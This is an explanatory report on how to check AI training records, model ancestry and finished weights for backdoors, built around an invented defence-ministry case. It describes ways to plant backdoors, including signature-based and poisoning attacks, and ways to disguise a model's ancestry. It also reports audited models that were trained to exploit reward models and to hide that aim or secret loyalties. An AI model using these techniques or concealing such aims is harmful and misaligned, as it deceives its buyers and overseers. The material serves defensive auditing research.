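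A verifier can avoid that weakness by choosing segments at random after the developer has committed to its record. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 segments are false, that a false segment always fails its re-run, and that the verifier re-runs 50. The chance that it misses all 10 is

(950/1,000) × (949/999) × … × (941/991) ≈ 60%

It therefore has about a 40% chance of catching at least one. The result depends heavily on how much of the record is false:

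| False segments | Chance of catching one with 50 re-runs | Re-runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.6% | 29 |
| 10 | 40% | 258 |
| 1 | 5% | 950 |

Fifty re-runs would take the company's cluster three days, and 950 would take 57 days. Random checks are therefore good at catching a company that invented a large part of its record, but poor at catching an insider who tampered with a single segment. One segment is enough for such an attack, since each covers 15 million documents and 250 poisoned ones would easily fit.

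The verifier could improve its odds of catching altered steps by concentrating on segments that look unusual. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) tested this on fine-tuning runs in *ReplayAudit* by ranking the steps according to unusual changes in the model's error and weights. In three runs, they made the training program adjust the weights four times as strongly as declared at 5 of the 200 steps, and the top 15% of the ranking contained 9 of the 15 altered steps. When they made the program skip updates instead, the top 15% contained only 1 of 15.

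In a separate timing test, the ranking shortened audits by 49% and 67% for two versions of the first kind of cheating, but lengthened them by 38% for skipped updates. These figures also assume that the auditor knows how many steps the attacker changed and how many of them rank highly. An attacker who understood the ranking would make changes that look ordinary, so a verifier should still choose many of its checks at random.

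### Replay without a tolerance

Newer systems make the calculation repeat exactly, so the verifier can compare hashes instead of allowing a tolerance. The verifier would then detect a change to even a single weight, provided it replays the step where the change happened.

In ReplayAudit, the company hashes every step of a fine-tuning job and seals the record before the auditor picks random steps to check. Each checkpoint contains the weights and everything else needed to resume training, such as the state of the random-number generator and the position in the data. Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and every step matched exactly. The auditor needed the same type of chip and the same software as the company.

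The team also planted three faults in a 100-step training job. A random audit of ten steps found one on its eighth check, where the recorded size of the weight change was zero but the replay gave 0.085. The audit stopped there, so it did not reach a skipped update that the team had also planted, but a separate check aimed at that step caught it. The audit took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training.

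Recording the steps added less than 1% to the training time. Forcing the chips to work in a fixed order added much more, bringing the total increase to between 13% and 50% for a model with 7 billion weights. That seems acceptable for a short job like the ministry's fine-tuning on supply reports.

Open-1B, which Gensyn released in September 2026, goes further because its training steps give the same result on different types of hardware. The training software fixes the order of every addition, treats extremely small numbers as zero on every chip, and calculates each random number from the seed and that number's position in the sequence. It also keeps the data in the same order regardless of how many machines take part.

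The model has 1.6 billion weights and was trained on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps. Gensyn published the data, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for each step, so anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer. Gensyn hopes volunteers will together replay every step of the run.

Donaghy and colleagues put the training time at about five times that of ordinary optimised training, so the invented company's 60-day run would take 300 days. Gensyn could train Open-1B on only about a tenth of the tokens that a comparable open model used, and Open-1B scores lower as a result. Few commercial developers would accept the delay, and fewer would publish their data.

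Some compromises need less computation. One is to calculate at higher precision and record which way each doubtful number was rounded, so that a verifier can round the same way. *Verde* (2025), which describes an earlier version of Gensyn's approach, objects that this is safe only if errors never spread beyond the extra digits, which nobody can guarantee. *TAO* (2025) keeps a tolerance but sets it separately for each type of operation, using the theoretical limits on rounding and the errors measured on real chips. If two parties disagree about a result, they narrow the dispute down to a single operation that takes little computation to check. This still leaves an attacker some room, but much less than one tolerance for the whole model would.

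### Testing what the model remembers

Choi and colleagues proposed a test that takes much less compute and can cover every segment. It works because a model predicts a document slightly better just after training on it, and this advantage then fades.

1. Before training, the company hashes all its documents and derives a random seed from the hashes. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing one letter of one document would produce a completely different order, so the company cannot start from finished weights and work back to a convenient dataset.
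2. The company leaves the last documents in that order out of training.
3. For each segment, the verifier takes about 1% of the documents and measures the model's error on them at the checkpoints before and after.
4. It subtracts each error from the average error on the documents left out. The result is a memory score, which should jump at the checkpoint where the company says it used the document.

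Suppose the average error on the documents left out is 2.50 throughout, and the company says it used a certain document in segment 7. With invented numbers, the test might give:

| Checkpoint | Error on the document | Memory score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.49 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 2.31 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 2.36 | 0.14 |

The jump at checkpoint 7 supports the company's claim. One document would be weak evidence, so the verifier averages over many.

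The main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, and the effect was clearer in a model with 1 billion. The test detected records that joined two separate runs, because the model's memory of earlier segments stopped abruptly at the join. It also detected invented checkpoints, as well as documents that the developer claimed to have used but had left out of training. It added 1.3% to the computation needed for training.

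Its main weakness is that the verifier can test only the declared documents, whose scores would look normal even if somebody had secretly added others. Re-running the segment did reveal additions of 5% from a different source, but 250 documents among 15 million would be less than 0.002%. According to the 2023 paper, its methods cannot detect backdoors planted with a little extra data or a small edit to the weights.

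The test also does not work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of that data during training, so nobody can fix its order in advance. This limitation matters more now than in 2023 because frontier developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning. The test is still useful in pre-training for choosing which segments to re-run.

### Proving the calculation without revealing it

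Re-running segments and testing memory both require the company to show its data and weights to the verifier. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this, because it convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

The company first commits to the secret values, such as the weights. It then translates the calculation into a huge set of small equations and produces a proof that the secret values satisfy them. The verifier can check the proof quickly without seeing the values, but producing it takes a lot of computation. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) cite a 2024 system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image-recognition model. They consider proving every step for a large language model impractical with current techniques.

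In their own system, the company commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some test text, and the company proves what score the hidden model gets on it. Despite the system's name, this does not prove how the model was trained. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second. The ministry could use such a proof to confirm a test result on a secret model, but would learn nothing about the model's training data.

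### The 2026 blueprint for frontier training

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argued that a working proof of concept for frontier pre-training could be ready in about 36 months. They expect it to add a single-digit percentage to the cost of training. Other researchers had earlier estimated the overhead at about 500,000 times the cost of training.

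Under this plan, the company first publishes hashes of its training procedure, starting weights and dataset. During the run, its chips hash some of the intermediate results in every layer at every step. Devices the auditor installed on the network cables hash the traffic between machines, which makes it harder for the company to fabricate records of a run that never happened. The auditor then picks a step and some random values within it. The company repeats the step and proves that those values match the hashes and follow from the declared calculation.

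Most of the saving comes from checking only a sample of the values. With the proposed 4,605 samples, the chance of missing an error that affects at least 1% of the values is about one in 10^20. The proof also follows the rounding that the chips do, whereas earlier systems proved a simplified version of the calculation.

The team had built and measured only a small part of this:

| Part | Status in June 2026 |
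|---|---|
| Making training repeat exactly | Measured on a model with 7 billion weights and eight chips: 1.6% to 8.2% slower |
| Hashing during training | Early version measured; 0.5% to 1.5% estimated for a better one |
| Proving one full step of a model with 405 billion weights | Estimated at 7 hours on 1,024 chips, or about $14,000 |
| Proving how a step calculates its changes to the weights | Not demonstrated in the chips' own arithmetic, even for a language model with 1 million weights |
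| An open, verified device for recording network traffic at full speed | Not built |

The single-digit figure is therefore an extrapolation from eight chips to many thousands. The measurement also left out tensor parallelism, a common way to split each layer across several chips. Existing software that made tensor parallelism exactly repeatable lost 64% to 89% of its communication speed. The team expects custom software to solve the problem, but has not written it.

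The plan covers only pre-training in one data centre, for models that use all their weights on every token. Many leading models use only some of their weights for each token, and covering reinforcement learning would need a further extension. The paper lists 13 open problems. The biggest risk it identifies is the missing proof of how a training step changes the weights, because a fundamental obstacle there would mean redesigning the whole protocol. The 36 months are best read as a target that depends on solving these problems.

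Exact matching is also difficult because chips occasionally produce wrong results without any warning. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of about one such error per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. The invented company's run would take 28.8 million chip-hours, so it could contain roughly 290 to 2,900 of these errors. Honestly recorded steps would sometimes fail the check, and an insider might pass off a deliberate change as a hardware fault.

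The plan's first purpose is to enforce limits on computing power by showing whether a developer trained a bigger model, or trained it for longer, than it declared. That kind of cheating affects a large part of the run, so a few checks would probably catch it. The ministry's insider is harder to catch. If only one of 100,000 steps is bad and the auditor checks 1,000 of them, the chance of finding it is about 1%.

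Proving all 100,000 steps at $14,000 each would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times the $100 million training budget that the paper assumes. Even a proof of the step where tampering occurred would cover only a sample of that step's values. It would probably miss an edit to ten neurons, which affects far less than 1% of the values, although an exact replay of the same step would catch it.

### When the recorded recipe is itself poisoned

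Like signed records and attested hardware, these checks would not expose poisoned documents that an insider added before the company calculated the root hash of its data. The memory test would confirm that the model had learned from them, and a zero-knowledge proof would show that the company had followed its recorded recipe exactly, including the poisoned documents. Xia and colleagues state that their system cannot detect this kind of poisoning.

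A verified run would still help the ministry, because any backdoor introduced by the training would have to come from the recorded data, code, settings or starting weights. Auditors could search those. The search is harder if the company keeps its data secret and offers only proofs. Under the blueprint, the company could prove that a public filter flags less than a certain share of the hidden documents, but this would help only if the filter could recognise the poisoned ones. Somebody the ministry trusts would still need to examine the data.

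## Testing finished weights for undeclared parent models

If the ministry holds the finished model, it can test one entry in the training record, the starting weights, without the company's help. If the company secretly started from another developer's model instead of random numbers, the finished weights will usually still resemble that model's.

### Why the publisher's country is not enough

*Models don’t have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study by Cisco and VAIL, examined 46 models that the American chip maker NVIDIA had published under the name Nemotron. According to public documentation, 27 of them started from Qwen models by the Chinese company Alibaba, nine from Meta's Llama and only ten from NVIDIA's own weights. 爱范儿's *OpenAI亲儿子反水，认中国模型做「赛博义父」* (2026) reports that Harvey, a legal AI company backed by OpenAI, built its Tenet model on Kimi K3, a model by the Chinese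 company Moonshot.

The publisher's country still matters for some purposes, such as determining which government can give the publisher orders. But if a ministry downloads a Chinese model and runs it on its own machines with no update channel, the developer has no continuing access. And a model labelled American may have inherited hidden behaviour from a foreign parent.

In the invented case, suppose the company also offers the ministry a small model for laptops and calls it the company's own work. Its real family might look like this:

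```
base model (China)
 |-- fine-tuned for coding (US) -------+
 |-- fine-tuned for French (France) ---+-- merged -- fine-tuned -- compressed -- laptop model

|
large model (the company) -- wrote training answers -----+
```

Merging combines the weights of several models, for instance by averaging them. Distillation means training one model on another's output, as the company did with its large model's answers. The ministry could not learn about the Chinese base model, or the two teams that modified it, from the company's name alone. Model-sharing sites often omit this information too. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a survey which found that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face document no parent.

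### Comparing the weights

Two developers who train from scratch start from different random numbers, and fine-tuning then moves most weights only slightly. Suppose a model had just three weights:

```
parent        0.80  -0.30   0.50
fine-tuned    0.81  -0.29   0.48    similarity to parent: 0.9997
unrelated    -0.20   0.60   0.70    similarity to parent: 0.01
```

The measure here is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are in proportion and about 0 when they have no common pattern. To judge how surprising a given similarity is, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, calculated a p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if the two models were independent. Their method works like this:

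1. Each layer of a model contains thousands of units in an arbitrary order. Shuffling the units along with their connections leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, and a different random start could just as easily have produced the shuffled version.
2. The tester makes 99 shuffled copies of the first model and measures how similar each one is to the second model.
3. If the models are independent, the original is no more likely than any of the copies to be the closest. If it is the closest of the 100, the p-value is 0.01.

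A faster version of the test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. In related models, a unit tends to pair with the one in the same position. Among all 210 pairs of 21 models of the same design, the test gave p-values close to zero for all 69 related pairs. One of the descendants, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train its ancestor, Llama 2. In four comparisons of Llama 2 with unrelated models, the p-values ranged from 0.16 to 0.88.

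Sharing training data does not make two models appear related under this test. Zhu and colleagues trained two models on one dataset from different random starts and tested them at four stages with four measures. The lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027, which is unremarkable for that many tests.

Ordinary changes to a model weaken the resemblance only a little. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) gives these scores for 21 descendants of GPT-2, where 1 is the strongest sign of descent:

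| Change to the model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Quantised | 0.999 |
| Small trained add-on merged into the weights | 0.998 |
| Fine-tuned with one pass over the data | 0.980 |
| 30% to 70% of the weights removed | 0.937 |

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, also called modelDNA, samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a model whose files total about 15 gigabytes. In a small test with eight candidate parents, it picked the right one for all 13 models and raised no false alarms in 107 wrong pairings. It missed SOLAR-10.7B, whose developer expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers. The tool can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model. For one model whose maker published a recipe of 36%, 34% and 30%, it calculated 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%.

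Some models, such as two sizes of Qwen2.5, belong to the same series without sharing a base. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, compared more than 110 pairs of models and found that earlier tests recognised a shared base but often confused same-series models with unrelated ones. They distinguished these models from unrelated ones better by tracking how the overall size of the weights changes from layer to layer. A same-series match suggests a common developer or training recipe, so the ministry should not treat it as proof that weights were copied.

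### Testing a model through its answers

If the ministry buys access to a service, it has no weights to compare. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that needs only the models' answers. The tester sends the same prompts to the suspect and the alleged parent and counts how often both give the same next token, then does the same with control models, which other developers built independently for similar purposes. Suppose the suspect and the alleged parent agree on 640 of 1,000 prompts, and no control pair agrees on more than 450. Chance would shift these counts by only about 30 either way, so the gap suggests that the suspect was derived from the alleged parent.

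The result depends heavily on the controls. If they differ from the parent for ordinary reasons, such as having been trained on other languages, an unrelated suspect could look like a relative. Simply comparing outputs can also mislead. Zhu and colleagues found that the predictions of CodeLlama, a descendant of Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2's than those of two unrelated models did.

The parent model's developer has better options. Like Choi and colleagues' test, *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) relies on the way a model's memorization of documents fades, which should leave traces of the order of the parent's training data in a descendant. An outsider could run the test only if the developer disclosed at least part of that order, and it requires either a lot of text from the suspect model or training extra models. A developer can also plant a secret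 fingerprint before release, although pruning (removing weights) can damage it. In *EverTracer* (2025), the highest success rate after one realistic kind of pruning was 72%.

### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

In 2026 Cisco released a free tool that compares two models, or scans one model against the fingerprints of about 150 base models. It looks at the models' designs first. If they don't settle the question, it calculates five signals from the weights:

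- how the model's internal representations of different tokens relate to each other
- how large those representations are, which partly reflects how common each token was in training
- the values in the normalisation layers, which later training hardly changes
- how the size of the weights varies from the first layer to the last
- how closely a sample of individual weights matches

The kit combines these into a score from 0 to 1 and counts pairs scoring 0.70 or more as related. In Cisco's own test of 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs, it classified 107 of the 111 correctly, or 96%. All four errors involved drastic changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers or rebuilding its vocabulary, so the kit seems to have missed four related pairs and wrongly matched none.

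Nobody outside Cisco appears to have published an evaluation of the kit's accuracy. The kit raised no false alarms in 56 pairs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 5%. Even a 1% rate would give an average of 1.5 false matches per scan, because each scan makes about 150 comparisons.

The first stage needs particular caution because, by Cisco's description, the kit can class two models as related if their designs are identical. Developers often copy a published design and train their own weights, as the OpenLLaMA project did with Llama's design. Cisco reports that the kit handled such pairs correctly, but a buyer should still ask for the weight scores.

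As a partial check, Chang and colleagues compared the kit with VAIL's separate method, which analyses how a model responds to fixed inputs. For each Nemotron model, they found the most similar models in each company's catalogue and counted how many were Qwen models.

| Documented base | Qwen share, Cisco (weights) | Qwen share, VAIL (behaviour) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% | 20.4% |
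| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

The averages from both methods put the three groups in the right order, but for at least one Nemotron model with a Qwen base, VAIL found no Qwen models among the 100 most similar. The study supports the general approach but does not measure how often the kit is right about a single model.

### Composer 2 and Solar Open

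In March 2026 the coding-software company Cursor launched Composer 2 without mentioning a base model. VentureBeat reports that a developer called Fynn used a program to inspect Cursor's traffic and found a model name containing "kimi-k2p5". Within hours a Cursor vice-president confirmed that the company had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and a co-founder said the omission was a mistake. Moonshot said Cursor had used the model under a commercial arrangement with a hosting company. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the company used it again for Composer 2.5.

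Cursor said in its defence that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 came from the base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). That share is a poor measure of what a model inherits, since Hu and colleagues showed that a backdoor from pre-training can survive later training. Customers could not have compared the weights because they never had them. They learned of the parent model only because Cursor had left that model's name in the traffic, and Fynn noted that the previous Composer model had blocked interception of such traffic.

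On 1 January 2026, Ko, the chief executive of Sionic AI, wrongly claimed that the Korean company Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. That would have broken the rules of a government project that required participants to train from scratch. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that Ko's evidence was a similarity of 96.8% in parts of the normalisation layers, and that Upstage replied that the similar section made up about 0.0004% of the model.

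The percentage was misleading because nearly all the weights in these layers are positive and of similar size. The lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) run in opposite directions, yet their cosine similarity is 0.99. Subtracting each list's average first brings it down to −1. Without this correction, even an unrelated Microsoft model scored 0.99 against Solar. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* subtracted the averages, and the similarity between Solar and GLM fell from 0.95 to 0.01, while a model that does descend from GLM stayed at 1.00.

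Upstage held a public session the day after the accusation and released training logs and checkpoints to show that it had started from random weights (Newsspace, 2026). Ko later apologised. These records were better evidence than any similarity score, because a similarity test can only fail to find a parent, whereas logs and early checkpoints can show a model developing from random weights. The ministry should ask the invented company for the same records.

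A 2025 dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE ended less clearly. An anonymous group used the method in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), which compares how widely the weights vary in each layer, and found a correlation of 0.927 with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models typically scored 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied the claim, and the analysis disappeared from the web. Bin Adil and Aamir write that no neutral party could rerun the analysis.

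### What the tests miss

Distillation is the largest gap in these tests. The student can start from its own random weights and learn only from the teacher's output, so Zhu and colleagues count the two models as independent, and modelDNA cannot detect the link. The student's behaviour may retain a faint trace of the teacher. VAIL's method found more Qwen models than expected near the Nemotron models with NVIDIA's own weights, possibly because NVIDIA had used Qwen to generate training data, but Chang and colleagues could not rule out other explanations.

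Accusations of distillation therefore tend to rely on other evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek and MiniMax had trained models with Claude, citing over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Rowe, 2026, *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, MiniMax Trained Models With Claude*). In July a White House official accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's leading model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying* (2026). International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) covers similar allegations about OpenAI's model. If the claims about Moonshot are right, an American product built on a Chinese model may have gotten some of its abilities from an American model.

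*FNF* (2026) explains that a developer can also disguise a model's descent by reordering and rescaling its weights, which defeats a direct comparison without changing the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test around two sets of weights that must stay in the same order as each other for the model to work. The test matches the two models' units using one set and checks whether the other set gives the same pairs. It still recognised a descendant after they had retrained individual layers from scratch, but unlike the first test, it doesn't give an exact probability. *SELF* (2025) also considers forgery, in which an attacker alters a model to resemble an unrelated one. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that published attacks have beaten fingerprints researchers had thought robust.

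Even an honestly run test can only find parents on its list. modelDNA has 37 base models and Cisco's kit has about 150, nearly all with public weights. A model built from a rival's stolen, unreleased weights would pass every public scan. The ministry could ask for an auditor to compare the two models privately, but the rival would have to agree.

Unclear results also need care, because toolmakers mostly worry about false accusations. Cisco classes a pair of models as independent when the evidence is ambiguous, which makes sense in a licensing dispute. For a defence ministry, a missed parent could do more harm than an unnecessary inquiry, so the ministry should ask for the score as well as the verdict and investigate any ambiguous score.

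None of these tests can identify a person. After a match with a Qwen model, the ministry would know that training probably began from that model's published weights, but not who at Alibaba prepared the data or which of the invented company's 1,000 people chose to use those weights.

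## Searching a finished model for backdoors

The ministry could worry less about who had worked on a model if it could show that the finished weights contained no backdoor. Cryptographers have proved that no practical test can rule out backdoors in some kinds of model. Researchers can find many simple backdoors in small language models, and the best evidence suggests that auditors do much better when they also have the training data.

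### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagined a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. They described two ways for the company to plant a backdoor. The first works in any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) and uses digital signatures:

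1. The company creates a secret key and a matching public key.
2. It adds a small calculation to the model. This treats one part of each loan application as a message and another part as a signature, and checks the signature with the public key.
3. Ordinary applications fail the check, so the model handles them normally.
4. To get somebody's loan approved, the company signs the application with the secret key and hides the signature in minor details, such as the last digits of the amount. The check succeeds and the model approves the loan.

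A tester who found even one input on which the clean and altered models differed would have forged a digital signature. The proof therefore depends on secure digital signatures existing and on the tester having realistic computing power. Someone who read the weights might notice the added calculation but still could not produce an input that triggered the backdoor.

The second method hides the backdoor even from a tester who has all the weights and the training data. The company follows the agreed training procedure exactly and tampers only with the random numbers it starts from. To distinguish these numbers from untampered ones, a tester would have to solve problems that cryptographers believe are too hard for any computer. Faithfully repeating the training run with the same random numbers would reproduce the backdoor, so a matching result doesn't rule one out. Goldwasser's team suggests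 that the verifier supply the random numbers, or that several servers generate them together.

### What the theory means for language models

The second method covers only two simple types of network, in which the first layer keeps its random starting values. Training a language model changes the weights in every layer, and the 2022 paper leaves open whether such a backdoor would survive that. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to neural networks in general and, with a further assumption, to language models. But the developer would first have to scramble the finished network with an advanced cryptographic technique, and the paper describes its constructions as purely theoretical. A ministry could also refuse to accept a scrambled model.

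The signature method is more worrying for a customer that buys access to a service. A dishonest provider could even put the signature check in the software around the model. The customer would see only the answers and could not expose the check with any realistic number of questions.

Most known backdoor attacks on language models use poisoned examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved that the usual kind of poisoning cannot have this protection. Poisoning teaches the model a rule for recognising triggers, and if the model can learn that rule from a certain number of labelled examples, a defender with the weights and the same number of examples can learn it too. Tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights were consistent with the proof. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the secret rule was learnable, and both did no better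 than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, which the ministry would not normally have. The proof also does not cover attackers who write to the weights directly or choose the random numbers. In the invented company, it would cover many of the attacks open to the 60 people who can add post-training data, but not those open to the 15 who can overwrite a checkpoint.

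### Removing a backdoor without finding it

People wash their hands without first looking for germs, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use this analogy for a defence that removes backdoors without detecting them. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers, keeping only the last two digits, and an attacker has rigged its answer to 17 + 25. The user picks a random number, say 40, and asks three other questions:

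```
17 + 40 = 57
25 - 40 = 85    (counting back from 100)
57 + 85 = 42    (keeping the last two digits of 142)
```

The user gets the right answer without asking the rigged question. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer protects against an unlucky choice.

The method depends on a known mathematical relation between the answers to different questions. The 2024 proofs cover tasks where the right answers roughly follow certain simple patterns, such as a linear formula or a short series of yes-or-no decisions. Summarising an intelligence report follows no such pattern, so the ministry could not use the method on its model.

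### What 3,000 clean answers prove

The simplest practical method is to ask the model many questions and look for bad answers. Suppose the ministry's testers pick 3,000 prompts at random from the kinds of request its staff make, and the model handles all of them properly. If it failed on 0.1% of such requests, the chance of seeing no failures would be

0.999^3,000 ≈ 5%

The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than 0.1% of similar prompts. That could still mean almost 1,000 failures in a million requests. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would take about 30,000 test prompts.

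Now suppose the model gives false stock levels only when a report contains one particular eight-digit shipment number. Even if every test prompt included a random eight-digit number, the chance of hitting the trigger in 3,000 attempts would be 3,000 in 100 million, or 0.003%. The 95% figure applies only to prompts like the ones in the test, and the attacker can choose a trigger that no tester would type. The model could still fail every time a real report contains that number.

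Random testing can still find faults that show up often, such as a constant political slant or a general loss of skill. But to find a backdoor, testers need some way to guess the trigger.

### Reconstructing the trigger

In February 2026 Microsoft researchers published a scanner that gets its guesses from the model itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples in their training data especially well. The scanner works in four steps:

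1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings. The output often includes poisoned training examples, complete with the trigger.
2. It looks for strings that keep recurring in the output.
3. It adds pieces of those strings to ordinary prompts and measures the effect. A trigger tends to make the model process it separately from the rest of the prompt, narrow the range of likely answers and move them away from the usual ones.
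4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

The team tested the method on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found working triggers in five of six models backdoored to write insecure code. The method didn't always need to find the exact trigger, because the smallest model responded about half the time to a single token of the trigger.

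These are good results for a method that needs no further training and no advance knowledge of the trigger. However, 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, which could still be as high as about 20%. The last step also used one measure for fixed responses and another for insecure code. A backdoor that made a model leave inconvenient paragraphs out of summaries would probably need its own measure. The researchers added their backdoors by fine-tuning, so the results do not show how well the scanner would find backdoors planted during pre-training.

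Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the weights, works best on fixed responses and has not yet been tried on models that handle images or sound. The scanner may also miss triggers that developers plant as fingerprints to identify their models.

Triggers based on meaning are harder to find than fixed strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the scanner's main premise on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. The paper's own method ranked that text second, between two meaningless strings of numbers. The text would not have set off the backdoor, and it would have given an auditor a topic to investigate only if the auditor took it more seriously than the numbers.

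Qin, Hua and colleagues made the task easier by assuming the auditor already knows the bad behaviour and wants to find its trigger, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their tools worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Other detectors look for backdoors in LoRA add-ons, which many people share online. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) presents a two-stage method for catching backdoored add-ons before deployment. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes a detector that examines only the statistical pattern of an add-on's weights, without running the model. On 400 clean and 100 poisoned add-ons for one model, Llama-3.2-3B, this detector was 97% accurate and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the clean ones.

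As with staff screening, most alarms could be false. If one add-on in 1,000 were poisoned, a scan of 10,000 could flag nearly 200 clean ones and at most 10 poisoned ones. A detector for add-ons also wouldn't cover the invented company's main model, whose weights all changed in training.

### Reading the model's internal activity

While a model processes a prompt, it produces many intermediate numbers. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate whether the model is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that, in models with planted backdoors, probes gave a prompt that set off the backdoor a higher score than one that did not more than 99% of the time. Some of these probes worked even though researchers built them from generic examples, without using the trigger.

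But a probe has nothing to detect until the trigger appears, so it is more useful as an alarm while the ministry is using the model than as a way to search the model beforehand. Banerjee and Aarne call this kind of monitoring AI control, and recommend it because developers may never be certain that a model is clean. The same probe might fail on a different family of models, or on a backdoor that an attacker designed to evade it.

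Investigators may also recognise a backdoor without being able to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. It uses sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into separate features. Some features identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the language switch. Suppressing certain other features could stop it.

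*Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by pushing the models' internal activity in a chosen direction. A direction based on the generic questions from an earlier Anthropic probe worked no better than a random one. One based on the trigger worked better, but a buyer would not know the trigger.

### Blind audits of altered models

Researchers can measure how well an audit works by hiding something in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this at Anthropic for their 2025 paper, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They made up 52 errors in the reward models that score a chatbot's answers during training, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a model on invented documents describing these errors, and then rewarded it for exploiting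 47 of them. It also exploited the other five, which suggests it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from the reward models. They also trained it to hide this aim.

Four teams then investigated the model. Three had the model and a sample of its training data, and all three uncovered the aim by finding the few documents about the errors. The fourth could only question the model through an API and did not uncover the aim.

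This is the best evidence that access to the training data helps, but it comes from only four teams. No team had only the data or only the weights, so the results don't show how much each helped. The invented documents stated the secret openly, which may have made the search unrealistically easy. The fastest team used sparse autoencoders, but Marks and colleagues found that a simpler search of the documents would have worked as well.

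Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested many more models. They gave each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, including secret loyalties, and trained it not to confess. An AI agent then audited each model with 13 different sets of tools. It identified the behaviour about 37% of the time with ordinary conversation alone, and more than 50% of the time with the best tools.

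Even these figures are generous, because the agent could submit up to ten guesses and only one had to be right. Every model tested had a hidden behaviour, so the test did not measure how often the agent would report one in a clean model. Ordinary conversation easily exposed behaviours that affected nearly every answer, such as flattery, but it often did not reveal a secret loyalty.

The two best tools used another model to produce many varied prompts. One model always gave positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but behaved normally with everyone else. The agent had that model write the user's side of conversations, and some of the users it wrote introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers, which revealed the trigger. Tools that read internal activity had mixed results, though one raised the success rate from 0% to 88% on a model with a hidden opposition to AI regulation. The agent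 also underused good tools, often trying one only five to ten times before returning to ordinary conversation.

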